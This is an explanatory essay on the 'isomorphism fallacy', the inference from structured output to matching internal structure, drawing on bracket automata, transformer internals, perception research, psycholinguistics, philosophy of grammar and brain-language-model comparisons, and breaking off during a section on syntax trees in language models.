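# The isomorphism fallacy: does structured output require a matching structure inside?

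## The inference from structured output to structured insides

The isomorphism fallacy is the mistake of inferring, from the formal structure of a system's output alone, that the system contains a structure that maps onto it. Linguists can describe English sentences with a grammar, and correct sums and proofs follow a short set of rules. When a speaker, a pocket calculator or a language model reliably produces such output, the output alone does not show that the system contains and applies the grammar or rules, though this is a natural assumption and may well be true in a given case. The name is not standard, but the objection is old and has had several other names.

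An isomorphism is a one-to-one correspondence between two structures that preserves all the relations among their parts. The days from Monday to Sunday and the numbers from 1 to 7 are isomorphic because each day has its own number, and a day comes earlier exactly when its number is smaller. A homomorphism also preserves relations, but it may lose detail by merging several parts into one. If Monday through Friday all get the number 0 and Saturday and Sunday get 1, a later day still never gets a smaller number than an earlier one, but the numbers no longer distinguish Tuesday from Thursday. A formal description is a grammar, algorithm or set of rules that fits a system's output, whether or not the system uses it.

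### The argument in steps

Written out, the inference runs like this:

1. The system's output fits a formal description.
2. Therefore the system contains states and operations that correspond to the parts and rules of that description.
3. Therefore the system produces its output by transforming those states with those operations.

Neither "therefore" is justified as it stands. The argument needs the rarely stated premise that only a mechanism which holds such states and transforms them could produce such output. Adding that premise makes the argument valid, but it is sound only if the premise is true. One counterexample would refute the premise. To establish it, someone would have to rule out every other mechanism, including those nobody has thought of.

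Defenders of the inference can make a weaker claim, that a mechanism mirroring the description is the best available explanation of the output. This is a respectable way to reason, and much of psychology depends on it. But the conclusion remains uncertain, and its likelihood depends on how many rival mechanisms there are and how much of the system's behaviour each one explains. The inference is a fallacy only when someone treats its conclusion as settled.

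In an interview that Tyl (2017) reproduced in *Interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton objects to inferring structured insides from structured output. He says the founders of symbolic AI saw a string of words come in and a string of words go out, and assumed that what lay between was "a string of words, or something like a string of words". He compares this to the idea, which nobody holds, that understanding the layout of a scene must happen in pixels because pixels come in. Hinton thinks a thought is a large vector, a list of numbers that stand for levels of neural activity, and that such vectors cause other vectors.

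The comparison with pixels is effective against anyone who infers the format of what lies between input and output from the format of the input and output themselves. The main defenders of inner symbols may never have reasoned that way. They hold the language of thought hypothesis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes as the proposal that thinking occurs in a mental language. In such a language, a word for whales and a word for mammals can combine into a sentence whose meaning depends systematically on the words and how they combine. This mental language resembles English in some respects, but the hypothesis does not depend on the fact that people talk.

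The best-known argument for this inference comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, and it starts from a pattern in what people can do. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) illustrates the pattern with the sentence "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". Anyone who can understand it can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". We would expect this if the thought contains the relation of introducing and the three people as separate parts, arranged in a tree, because the second thought has the same parts in different places. The same goes for inference. A rule that replaces a name with "someone" leads from the original sentence to both "Someone introduced Bill to Claire" and "Ann introduced someone to Claire". A neural network that draws the first conclusion won't necessarily draw the second.

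The claim is about what networks do by default. Training might well give a network the whole pattern of abilities, and the dispute would then be whether a satisfying explanation must make that pattern unavoidable or can attribute it to training. Either way, this argument is better than the one Hinton attacks, because it appeals to how abilities are connected, which a list of well-formed sentences does not reveal. It is still an inference to the best explanation, so a rival mechanism that produced the same pattern would weaken it.

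### Brackets and a counter

Balanced brackets are about the simplest output that has a tree. A grammar with two rules generates all of them:

- S → ( S ) S
- S → nothing

S is a placeholder. You make a string by starting with a single S and replacing each S with one of the two right-hand sides until none is left. The string `(()())` takes three uses of the first rule and four of the second. The record of which replacement happened where is a tree. With its empty branches removed, this tree shows an outer pair of brackets around two inner pairs side by side. Every balanced string has exactly one such tree.

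Now take a machine that has never had anything to do with trees. It has one counter, which starts at 0. It adds one for every opening bracket and subtracts one for every closing bracket. If the counter would fall below zero, the machine rejects the string, and if the counter stands at zero when the string ends, the machine accepts. On `(()())` it goes through these values:

| Symbol read | ( | ( | ) | ( | ) | ) |
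|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter afterwards | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The machine accepts exactly the strings that the grammar generates, but it stores only the depth, the number of brackets still open, and not the tree. The counter stands at 2 after both `((` and `(()(`, although the second string also contains a finished pair, and from then on the machine treats the two cases alike. Opening a bracket anywhere in a tree always corresponds to adding one to the counter, and closing a bracket to subtracting one, so the mapping from partly built trees to counter values is a homomorphism. It is not an isomorphism, because many trees share a value. The 16,796 balanced strings with ten pairs of brackets each have their own tree, but the counter needs only the eleven values from 0 to 10 to process them all.

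An observer who writes down the counter's successive values, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, can reconstruct the tree, because each rise opens a pair and each fall closes one. But the machine holds only the latest value at any moment, so the tree is in the observer's record and not in the machine.

So the hidden premise is false for this grammar. It would be a mistake to conclude that output never constrains what is inside, and a small change to the task shows why. Add square brackets, with a rule S → [ S ] S, and give the machine a second counter for them. The string `([)]` is not balanced, because the round bracket closes while the square one inside it is still open. The two counters do not register this:

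| Symbol read | ( | [ | ) | ] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round counter | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Square counter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neither counter falls below zero and both end at zero, so the machine wrongly accepts the string. With two kinds of bracket, a correct machine has to track the order of the open brackets as well as their number. Ten open brackets can form 1,024 different sequences, but two counters can distinguish only eleven cases. The usual solution is a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at its end. The machine adds each opening bracket to the list, and each closing bracket must match the last item, which the machine then removes.

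Even the stack holds less than the tree, because it drops each pair of brackets once the pair is complete. After reading either `(` or `([])[](`, it holds the same single open bracket, although the second string also contains three completed pairs. The output sets a minimum on the distinctions any correct machine must make between inputs, and a theorem of automata theory makes that minimum exact. A system may hold more than the minimum, but its correct answers don't show how much more.

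Two systems are output-equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, whatever happens inside them. For strings of round brackets, the counter machine is output-equivalent to a program that builds the whole tree and then answers yes or no. They are equivalent only on that question, because the program can also use its tree to find the partner of each closing bracket, which the counter alone can't do. Systems can also agree on every input tested and differ on others. A table that lists all 23,713 balanced strings of two to twenty symbols gives perfect answers up to that length but fails on the first balanced string of twenty-two. A table of this kind could pass any finite test, though the size it would need is a fair reason to doubt that a given system uses one.

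Errors are often more informative than correct answers here. The machine with two counters agrees with the stack on many strings, but its error on `([)]` distinguishes them. Hinton uses similar evidence in a talk for the National Science Foundation's *CISE Distinguished Lecture Series*. He asks the audience to imagine a wire cube, turn it until one corner is directly above the opposite one, and then point to the other corners. Most people point to four places, all at the same height. There are actually six other corners, and they form a zigzag ring. Hinton concludes that people know a shape relative to axes they impose on it, and that they divide it into parts relative to those axes. He rejects the inference from words to inner words, but he too is inferring inner structure from behaviour. Unlike the inference he rejects, this one starts from a specific mistake that a system without such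 axes would have no particular reason to make.

### From text to activations and back

Most of the disputes in which the fallacy now matters concern language models, which work with vectors throughout. The current type of model, the transformer, first splits the text into words or fragments of words and looks up a vector for each. A series of layers then revises each vector in light of the others. In the lecture, Hinton gives the example of "may" without its capital, which could be a month, a woman's name or a verb as in "you may go". If the words before it are "Friday the 13th of", its vector should move towards the month. A layer does this through a process called attention. It computes three new vectors from each word's vector: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of "may" with the key of every word in view, number by number, and adds up the products, so that a good match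 gives a high score. It then turns the scores into proportions and mixes the words' values into the vector for "may" in those proportions. A small network transforms each vector separately before the next layer begins. After the last layer, the model uses the final vector to give every word or fragment in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

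A model's activations are the vectors it computes at each layer, and they change with each input. Its weights, the numbers that determine how a layer makes queries, keys and values, come from training and stay fixed while the model runs. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues for keeping the two apart when asking what a network represents, and against expecting a single answer for the whole network. For example, the numbers that some models assign to fragments of words have no meaningful relation to what the fragments stand for, while distances between activations can mirror relations among things.

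None of this settles whether a language model contains the tree of a sentence. No one put a tree into the model described above, but no one put a list of balanced strings into the counter machine either. A vector with thousands of entries can hold a lot of information, possibly including a tree.

### What "contains the structure" can mean

Part of the trouble is that the phrase covers claims of very different strength.

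Structure is decodable if an outside observer can recover it from the system's internal states. Researchers usually test for this by training a probe, a small model that predicts some property, such as a word's grammatical role, from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in a form it can extract. This may reveal little about the system, however. Readers can recover grammar from the text alone, so a powerful enough probe could do the parsing itself. The system may also never use the information the probe finds.

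Structure is causally used if an intervention that alters it changes the output in the predicted way. Suppose the counter machine is stopped after the third symbol of `(()())`, when the counter stands at 1, and the counter is set to 2. If the machine uses the counter to measure depth, it should now reject the string but accept it with an extra closing bracket at the end, and it does both. *Beyond Pattern Matching* describes comparable research on language models. This research found that models represent spatial relations, the order of events and the truth or falsehood of statements as directions among their activations, and that changing these representations alters what the models do.

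Mallory makes a similar distinction in philosophical terms. Relations among a system's internal states may match relations in the world, but they represent those relations only if some computation in the system acts on the internal relations. Attention meets this condition because multiplying a query with a key is an operation on the relation between two vectors. A recurrent network, an older design, compresses all the text it has processed into a single vector and has no operation that compares the vectors of different words, so it cannot use any pattern in the distances between them.

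An internal state has constituent structure if it consists of reusable parts in definite positions, as a sentence consists of words. Fodor and Pylyshyn require this of thoughts. The bracket example shows that structure can be decodable and causally used without obviously having constituents. Instead of a stack, the machine can use a single number that starts at 1. It doubles the number for an opening round bracket, and doubles it and adds one for an opening square bracket. For a closing bracket, it checks that the number is even if the bracket is round, or odd and greater than 1 if it is square, then halves the number and drops any remainder. It rejects the string if a check fails, and accepts it if the number ends at 1. On `([)]` the number goes to 2 and then to 5, so the machine correctly rejects the string at the closing round bracket because 5 is odd.

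That one number fixes the complete order of the open brackets, and every later step depends on it. But it may or may not have a separate part for each bracket. In binary, 5 is 101: a leading 1, then a 0 for the round bracket and a 1 for the square one, each in its own position. A machine could also store the number as the height of water in a tank, and then no portion of the water would represent the square bracket. The arithmetic and the outputs would be the same. It seems that no amount of output can show whether a state has constituents, and that finding out requires looking at how the system stores its states and which operations it can perform on them.

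Hinton's lecture shows that the dispute over constituents is narrower than the interview suggests. He argues that people divide what they see into parts and parts of parts, and that a network that sees as people do needs some equivalent of the resulting tree. A conventional computer sets aside a piece of memory for each node of the tree and stores pointers between them. A neural network cannot do this, because each neuron's job is fixed by weights that change too slowly to give it a new job for every image. Hinton's proposal, an imaginary system called GLOM, gives every location in an image a vector at each of several levels. Locations that belong to the same nose come to share a vector at one level, and locations that belong to the same face come to share one at the level above. An observer could draw the tree from these groups of matching vectors, although no neuron stands for a node. Hinton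 therefore accepts tree structure inside the network but rejects the idea that it must take the form of symbols in a row.

Full isomorphism is probably too strict a standard for any of these claims. Mallory once defined representation partly in terms of isomorphism but now uses homomorphism instead, because a system may well have several internal states that stand for the same thing. In the bracket machines, one state instead corresponds to several trees, but in both cases a system can work without a one-to-one match.

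### Older names for the same dispute

The word "isomorphism" entered this debate through the study of perception. In 1920 the Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler proposed what he later called the principle of isomorphism, which holds that "the organization of experience and the underlying physiological facts have the same structure". Vernazzani's *Psychoneural Isomorphism* presents the concept as an aid in the search for the neural basis of the mind, but one that has caused much confusion. Köhler's own, modest version covered how a scene falls into groups and parts but not its colour or brightness, and it did not require things that are side by side in view to be side by side in the brain.

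Later researchers often took it more literally. *Finding out about filling-in* (Pessoa, Thompson and Noë, 1998) named the literal version analytic isomorphism, the doctrine that an explanation of perception is inadequate unless it ends in a stage of neural activity that matches the experience. One of the paper's examples is an illusion in which two rectangles have the same luminance everywhere except close to their shared border, but viewers see two uniform areas, the left brighter than the right. Someone who accepts the doctrine would reason that because the viewer experiences two even surfaces with a step between them, neural activity at some stage in the brain must also be spread evenly over two areas with a step between them. Since the eye receives no such pattern, they would conclude that the brain must have filled it in. The argument about language models starts from a text rather than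 an experience, but it has the same hidden premise.

Pessoa and colleagues reject the doctrine, mainly because it depends on a "bridge locus", a particular place in the brain where activity immediately underlies what the viewer experiences. They think researchers should abandon that idea because the neural basis of an experience may well be distributed, for instance over groups of cells linked only by the timing of their activity. They add that a match would be plausible only if each type of experience were identical with one particular type of brain state, which nobody has shown. They still accept that filling-in happens, because on their reading of the experiments, measurements show activity in the brain spreading across a surface in some cases. Their position is a useful model for cases in which researchers have examined the insides of a language model, because it rejects the inference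 but leaves open whether the conclusion is true.

Pessoa and colleagues find the same assumption in the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a critic of filling-in. Dennett imagined a room papered with hundreds of identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe. A visitor sees at once that they are all Marilyns, yet the eye can resolve only a few of them sharply. Dennett supposed that the brain does not fill in the rest and merely labels the region "more Marilyns", and he concluded that the visitor's impression of seeing them all is in some sense an illusion. Pessoa and colleagues reply that this follows only if really seeing hundreds of Marilyns requires a matching picture in the brain. That is analytic isomorphism again, but used to infer from a missing picture that the visitor doesn't really see them all. Someone who concludes that a language model has no real command of grammar because they find no grammar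 inside it makes the same assumption.

Commentators on the article disagreed about its rejection of analytic isomorphism. Van Gulick (1998), in *Analytical isomorphism and Marilyn Monroe*, found the evidence on filling-in compelling but the rejection more problematic. Pishva (1998), in *The practical and conceptual case against isomorphism*, supported the rejection and proposed homomorphism as the better concept.

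Another commentator, the philosopher Irene Appelbaum, applied the objection to speech. Listeners hear speech as a series of separate sounds, much like letters, but the sound wave does not divide up that way, since the same consonant takes different acoustic forms depending on its neighbours. Appelbaum wrote in the commentary that researchers had treated this mismatch as the field's central problem for nearly fifty years, and had looked for a hidden unit that stays constant whenever listeners hear the same consonant. Two leading theorists, Alvin Liberman and Ignatius Mattingly, had declared in 1985 that such units must exist because any adequate theory requires them. The search had produced one candidate, which covered a single class of consonants and was present about 85 per cent of the time. *The Dogma of Isomorphism* (Appelbaum, 1999) developed the case into a history of the field, and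 argued that the field's apparent break with the "alphabetic conception of speech" had entrenched that conception.

Appelbaum's complaint is strongest against the "must". Whether speech has letter-like units is a separate question, on which researchers disagree. In *Perception of the Speech Code Revisited*, Fowler, Shankweiler and Studdert-Kennedy returned to a classic 1967 paper, which held that such units exist in speakers' knowledge of their language but not in the movements of the mouth or in the sound. Their subtitle states their conclusion that speech is alphabetic after all. If they are right, the field was looking for something real, but Liberman and Mattingly were still not justified in assuming it in advance.

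There is a similar dispute about grammar. Many linguists and philosophers hold that a theory of a language should describe the speaker's brain at a high level of abstraction. Some have taken this to mean that the steps by which the theory derives a sentence must be isomorphic to something in the brain. The philosopher Crispin Wright objected to this in the 1980s, in a dispute with the philosopher Gareth Evans. *Linguistic Structure and the Brain* argues that later replies have not answered Wright's objection and that people have simply forgotten it. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon has made a related criticism of formal linguistics on biological grounds.

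## Transformational grammar and the human brain

In 1957, the linguist Noam Chomsky published a new kind of grammar, transformational grammar, which describes a sentence by the steps that lead to it. In the early 1960s, psychologists began timing people to test whether the brains of speakers and listeners go through these steps. If they do, sentences with more steps should take longer to produce or understand.

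### Two trees for every sentence

"Jane liked the old woman" and "The old woman was liked by Jane" have different subjects, but in both Jane does the liking. Transformational grammar handles this by giving each sentence two trees. The deep structure marks the grammatical relations, such as who likes whom. The surface structure groups the words as people pronounce them. A transformation is a rule that turns one tree into another.

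In the 1957 version, rules much like those for brackets first build a tree whose bottom line is:

Jane – past – like – the old woman

The passive transformation applies to any line of this form. It swaps the two noun phrases, puts "by" in front of the one that now comes last, and inserts "be" together with a participle ending, written "en":

the old woman – past + be + en – like – by Jane

Another rule attaches each ending to the verb on its right, so that past and "be" give "was", and "en" and "like" give "liked". The active sentence also needs this rule but skips the passive transformation, so its derivation is one step shorter. In 1965 Chomsky moved the choice between active and passive into the deep structure, where a marker made the transformation compulsory, but the passive still took more steps.

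### Timing the transformations

The most direct way to build a grammar into a listener is analysis by synthesis. The listener generates candidate sentences with the grammar, compares each with the incoming speech and stops at a match. The steps that produced the match then give the structure of the sentence. Fodor, Bever and Garrett (1968), in *The Development of Psychological Models for Speech Recognition*, pointed out that such a device could in principle always find the right structure, but that a correct model of people would also need to have more difficulty with the sentences that people find harder. They gave the name "derivational theory of complexity" to the hypothesis that the number of rules a grammar needs to generate a sentence measures how hard the sentence is. *Syntacticians have effectively used just one kind of probe* (2014) attributes the simplest version of the idea to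 a 1963 chapter by Chomsky and the psychologist George Miller.

Miller had already tried it out with Kathryn McKean and Dan Slobin. They gave people two columns of sentences in scrambled order and asked them to match each sentence in one column with its altered counterpart in the other. People knew in advance which change to make, for instance from active to passive. To find out how long the searching itself took, the experimenters also had people look for unaltered sentences. They assumed these numbers of steps:

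| Sentence given | Sentence to find | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Negative | 1 |
| Active | Passive | 1 |
| Negative | Passive negative | 1 |
| Passive | Passive negative | 1 |
| Active | Passive negative | 2 |
| Negative | Passive | 2 |

The last pair takes two steps because the reader must first undo the negative and then apply the passive. The results came out in the predicted order, and making a sentence both negative and passive took about as long as the two separate changes combined. Miller and McKean repeated the experiment in 1964 with better equipment, which showed each sentence briefly and separated the time for changing it from the time for finding the result. They again found that more transformations took longer.

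In these tasks, people had to turn one sentence into another, so two changes unsurprisingly took longer than one. The results reveal little about what people do when they just listen. Harris Savin and Ellen Perchonock avoided this problem in 1965. They read people a sentence followed by eight unrelated words, and asked them to repeat the sentence exactly and then as many of the words as they could. People remembered fewer words after sentences with more transformations, as if each transformation took up room in memory. Passives are longer than actives, which could explain part of this. But people also remembered fewer words after questions, and "Has the boy hit the ball?" is exactly as long as "The boy has hit the ball".

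Later experiments produced counterexamples. Slobin asked people whether sentences were true of pictures, and found that the extra time they needed for passives largely disappeared when only one reading made sense. Flowers can't water a girl, so "The flowers are watered by the girl" was about as easy as its active version. "The boy was hit" was no harder than "The boy was hit by someone", although the grammar derived the short sentence from the long one with an extra deletion. Adjectives were an even bigger problem for the theory. The grammar derived "the old woman" from something like "the woman who is old", so "Jane liked the old woman" should have been harder than "Jane liked the woman who is old", but it wasn't.

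Fodor and colleagues had already concluded in 1968 that how hard a sentence is to understand does not depend directly on the number of grammatical operations. It depended partly on the verb, which suggested that listeners use clues in individual words to guess the structure. Listeners also seemed to divide speech into roughly clause-length stretches. When a click interrupted a recorded sentence, for example, people tended to report it as closer to a clause boundary than it was. The same three researchers drew a lasting distinction in their 1974 book *The Psychology of Language*. They judged that the evidence supported the structures that the grammar assigns to sentences, but not the transformations as operations that people carry out.

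The experiments refuted the grammar as a theory of processing only if the brain carries out transformations one at a time and each takes measurable time. A brain that could carry out several at once, or some almost instantly, could use the whole grammar without the predicted delays. But if that is possible, the early results no longer support the grammar either. The grammar also kept changing. *Generative complexity and psycholinguistics* (Fortis, 2023) describes psychologists struggling to keep up with its revisions, while linguists were reluctant to submit their constructs to psychological tests at all.

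### Deacon's alternative

In *Language as an Emergent Function*, Deacon (2005) argues that the search for the grammar's counterparts in brains and genes had failed for nearly half a century because it rested on a bad inference. He first explains that formal grammars fit language so well because linguists reverse-engineered them, adjusting the rules until they produced the right sentences. This explanation is slightly incomplete, since a grammar can also be right about sentences that nobody considered while writing it. That is a real achievement, but any system with the same output would get those sentences right too.

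He then draws a comparison with the immune system, which makes antibodies that fit invaders the body has never met. In the mid-twentieth century, biologists thought this required instructions. Either the genes held an enormous code for all the antibodies, or an antibody took its shape from the invader on contact. Both ideas were wrong. The body blindly produces many different antibodies, a few happen to fit, and the cells that make those multiply. So scientists have been mistaken before in believing that only instructions could produce such precise and open-ended results. This can't show that they are mistaken about language too, since it took a worked-out alternative with evidence behind it to settle the matter for antibodies.

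The reason Deacon finds most compelling is that human brains have no structure that other primate brains lack. Even Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the classic language areas, have counterparts in other primates, where they don't control even simple calls. This is strong evidence against a separate grammar organ but weaker evidence against grammatical computation, because old tissue with new connections might do new things.

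Deacon then proposes that grammars get the order of events backwards. In a grammar, words come first and rules assemble them into phrases and sentences. An embryo develops the other way round, starting as a whole without parts and gradually differentiating into limbs and organs. Deacon suggests that a sentence begins as a general readiness to communicate, such as to answer a question. Within that state a rough predication forms, something to say about something, still without words. Regions around Wernicke's area then settle the sounds of the content words, while regions around Broca's area settle the order of the slots and the small grammatical words that mark them. Articulation comes last. The early states change slowly and persist while the later, faster ones unfold within them, so each stage limits the options for the next.

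The effects of brain damage fit this sequence reasonably well. People with damage to the midline of the frontal lobes may stop speaking, as if they lacked the impulse to begin. People with Wernicke's aphasia may say "chair" for "bed" in a fluent sentence with its grammatical words in place, whereas people with Broca's aphasia keep much of their vocabulary but lose the grammatical words. But a more conventional model, in which a speaker settles on a meaning, picks a sentence frame and then fetches words to fill it, would predict much the same. Deacon's proposal differs in treating words as the end products of the process rather than its ingredients, and the aphasias don't obviously test that difference. He calls the proposal "merely a first speculative suggestion of another way of tackling this mystery" and admits that it has less descriptive power than even the simplest formal grammar.

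### What would make a grammar real in a speaker?

Chomsky has an answer to the timing experiments and to much of Deacon's argument. Since 1965 he has distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge. A grammar describes the knowledge, not the order in which a speaker puts a sentence together, so "Jane" need not exist in anyone's head before "Jane liked the old woman" does. Fortis suspects that Chomsky was partly protecting linguistics from psychologists when he insisted that linguists could establish the psychological reality of their theories by their own methods.

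The distinction disposes of the derivational theory of complexity, but not of the claim that the speaker knows these particular rules. Campbell (1998), in *Why Chomskyan Linguistics is Antipsychological*, objects to that claim. A linguist writes rules and asks native speakers which sentences are good. If the rules allow "Bill Clinton is highly improbable to be impeached" and speakers reject it, the linguist revises the rules. Rules that survive many such tests describe the good sentences, but Campbell sees no reason to conclude that they help the speaker produce those sentences. A physicist could write equations that describe every sinkerball thrown by the baseball pitcher Greg Maddux, but nobody would say that Maddux knows the equations.

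The comparison with a thrown ball works against the bare inference from structured output to a matching structure inside, but it is unfair in one respect. A ball follows Newton's laws whoever throws it, whereas no law of nature outside the speaker keeps sentences grammatical. Something in the speaker therefore has to account for the regularity, even if it looks nothing like the linguist's rules.

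In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished between behaviour that fits a rule and behaviour guided by one. Behaviour fits a rule whenever it conforms to it. A rule guides behaviour only when the person knows the rule and can state it. Native speakers fit the rules of English grammar but mostly can't state them, so Chomsky needs something in between, a rule that guides speakers who are unaware of it. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what evidence there could be for it when two different grammars fit equally well. For example, if the rule S → ( S ) S in the previous section's bracket grammar is changed to S → S ( S ), the grammar still generates exactly the balanced strings. But the string `()()` gets a different tree, because the first use of the new rule produces the right-hand pair instead of the left-hand one. Someone who only ever judges whether strings are balanced fits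 both grammars, and Quine asked what it would mean to say that one of them guides this person.

Gareth Evans gave an answer in 1981, using theories of meaning instead of syntax. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into a hundred sentences. One theory of this language lists the meaning of each sentence. Another has a clause for each name, a clause for each predicate and one clause for combining them, twenty-one in all. Both give every sentence the same meaning, so a speaker's use of the sentences can't decide between them, but the pattern in which the speaker gains and loses abilities can. Suppose a speaker meets a new name in a couple of sentences and at once understands it with all ten predicates, or loses all ten sentences with that name together after an injury. Then a single state probably underlies those ten abilities, just as a single clause underlies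 the ten meanings in the shorter theory. A speaker who had memorised a list would learn and lose the sentences one by one.

Martin Davies made this a general requirement. Wherever the theory uses the same clause to derive several sentences, the speaker's corresponding abilities must have a common cause. This again requires matching structure, but in the causes of those abilities. Observations of learning, forgetting and brain damage could show that the match is missing.

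Crispin Wright objects that a common cause need not be knowledge of anything. If some state of the brain causes all ten abilities, a physiologist could describe that state and its effects without mentioning the clause about the name. Adding that the speaker tacitly knows the clause seems to explain nothing further. The objection is serious for anyone who holds, with Chomsky, that a grammar is the content of a speaker's knowledge, but less serious for the more modest claim that the speaker's abilities divide causally in the way the theory divides them.

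Some linguists go well beyond the modest claim and treat grammars as physical objects. Levine (2018), in *'Biolinguistics'*, quotes Chomsky's 1983 statement that a speaker's grammar and the universal grammar behind it are "real objects, part of the physical world". A critic had remarked that syntax trees should then show up in brain scans, and two linguists replied in 2006 that the remark had more to do with the limits of scanners than with language. Levine thinks this confuses a drawing with what it depicts. A syntax tree records which parts of a sentence contain which others and what order they come in. Brackets record the same information, and nobody expects to find brackets in a scan. He adds that decades of research had identified no neural structure for any specific grammatical rule.

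The study described in NIH's *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* (2026) used electrodes to record single neurons in the brains of eight patients as they talked. The recordings covered 579 neurons and nearly 2,000 sentences, according to 季 (2026) in *大脑如何构建句子？* ("How does the brain build sentences?"). About 9 per cent of the neurons responded to a word's part of speech, and some others tracked how deep the word sat in the sentence's syntax tree. So neurons carry more information about grammar than Levine's summary suggests. But as with the bracket counter, tracking depth is not the same as representing a whole tree, and the recordings show only that depth can be decoded from the neurons, not that the brain uses it.

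### A network that learned the past tense

In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a small neural network that seemed to follow a rule of English without containing one. It received the sound of a verb's stem, such as "walk", as a pattern over 460 units, each standing for a combination of sound features in neighbouring positions. A single layer of connections linked these to another 460 units for the past tense, and training adjusted the connections after each attempt to reduce the error. Regular and irregular verbs used the same connections, with no explicit rule for adding "-ed" and no list of exceptions.

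The network started with ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and got them right. After Rumelhart and McClelland added 410 more, most of them regular, it began to make errors such as "comed", then gradually recovered. Children may likewise say "came" early on, later "comed", and eventually "came" again. Psychologists had taken such errors as a sign that the child has discovered the -ed rule and is applying it too widely. The network also produced correct past tenses for many verbs it had not been trained on.

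Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 with a long list of the network's failures. It produced "membled" for "mail" and "squakt" for "squat", errors that people with a rule for "-ed" tend not to make. Because its only input was the sound of the verb, it had to treat "ring" and "wring" alike, although their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung". It also could not handle the baseball player who "flied out", where speakers use the regular ending because this verb comes from the noun "fly". Pinker and Prince also traced the dip in performance to the training schedule. The network's errors appeared when many regular verbs were suddenly added to its vocabulary, and they found no such sudden change in what children hear.

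These objections work well against the network as a model of children. "Ring" and "wring" are especially damaging because they sound the same but have different past tenses, so any system that maps only sounds to sounds must get one of them wrong, however it is trained. A richer network could take meaning into account, so this is a limit of one design. Rumelhart and McClelland's more general point still holds, because their network produced a good deal of rule-like output, including output for new words, without anyone having written a rule into it. Pinker and Prince argued from the network's mistakes, which can help distinguish mechanisms that give the same correct answers.

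### When model activations predict brain activity

Language models are the much larger descendants of that network, and they have revived the dispute. In *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) argue that these models and the human brain have come to handle language in similar ways. They think both represent words and their contexts as patterns of activity across many units and learn from statistical regularities in use. They distinguish rules, which are compact and symbolic and apply beyond experience, from conventions, which are complex regularities that a system absorbs from examples. On their account, a speaker or language model that produces "the keys to the cabinet were missing" has mastered a convention. Another such convention is that one can drive somebody crazy but not drive them sad, which no simple rule seems to cover.

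Much of their evidence comes from encoding models. To build one, researchers typically record people's brain activity while they listen to a story or talk to each other, then give a language model the same words. They fit weights that predict the activity at each electrode, or at each point in a scan, from the model's activation for each word, and test those weights on words left out of the fitting. In one study with about a hundred hours of conversation, activations from a speech recognition model predicted brain activity far better than phonemes and parts of speech did.

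Nastase and colleagues say that such a result does not, on its own, show that the brain uses a similar architecture or algorithm. They claim only a shared format, a distributed code with many dimensions. They also decline to conclude that syntax trees drive a model's computations, even though researchers can recover something like these trees from its activations.

*No country for old linguists* (Murphy, 2026) replies that Nastase and colleagues don't keep to this caution. Murphy accepts that a match between model and brain can limit the hypotheses about mechanism, but not that it can identify one. He points out that their article moves from the match to "shared computational principles" and ends by calling language models a "fully mechanistic model" of language. That phrase may be harmless, since a language model is a mechanism that produces language, whatever the brain does. But the article's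 conclusion also attributes the success of language models to the same computational principles that govern biological brains, and here Murphy has a point. Nastase and colleagues would not accept a tree recovered from a model's activations as proof that the model computes with trees, so they should not accept brain activity predicted from those activations as proof that the model and the brain share computational principles.

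Predicting brain activity with a language model is easier than it looks. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) observes that if two systems behave the same way, they must represent some of the same features, so some match has to exist. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) describes a well-known result in which GPT2-XL accounted for all the explainable variation in one set of brain recordings. The researchers who found it took it as a sign that the brain may also be optimised to predict the next word. But models with random weights, which have learned nothing, also predict brain activity better than chance. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), the match held across languages and model designs, but neither the models' predictions nor their compression of information explained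 why some layers matched better than others. The paper favours the explanation that model and brain share a stable representation of the text's content, which they could do while computing in different ways.

An intervention gives better evidence for a shared mechanism. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports that models trained so that their activations predicted brain activity less well became worse at linguistic tasks, especially at syntax and meaning. So the models need the information that predicts brain activity. This still doesn't show that models and brains share a mechanism, because any system that handles syntax and meaning needs information about them, and removing that information should do harm however the system uses it.

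In the recordings from the eight patients, very few neurons responded to both grammar and meaning, which is also a challenge for the view that the brain has a single mixed code for the two. The finding does not yet refute that view, because Nastase and colleagues cite other recordings in which single neurons did respond to mixtures of linguistic features, and a code can be mixed across a population even when most of its neurons are specialised.

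A more demanding test uses sentences such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", which contain the same words, so shared vocabulary can't account for a match in meaning. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) reports a brain imaging study of such sentences, which suggests that language models organise their meanings quite differently from people. If that holds up, brains and models differ in how they represent who did what to whom, which deep structure was meant to record. The brain might still keep track of this without building a tree.

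## Syntax trees in language models

Researchers can read and change every number inside an open language model, which nobody can do with a brain, so they can look for a syntax tree directly. Most of this research uses dependency trees, which link words to each other instead of grouping them into phrases. In "Dogs chase old cats", the verb "chase" is at the top, "dogs" and "cats" hang from it as subject and object, and "old" hangs from "cats".

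Subject-verb agreement is one behaviour that makes people expect a syntax tree inside a language model. After "The keys to the cabinet", a good model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", even though "cabinet" is the nearer noun. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a stricter test by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models only on text in which the subject and verb were next to each other. The models still got agreement right in new sentences with many words between the two. This is good evidence against the rule "agree with the nearest noun", which would have worked throughout the training text. But a model could also get the cabinet example right without a tree, by following the rule "agree with the first noun".

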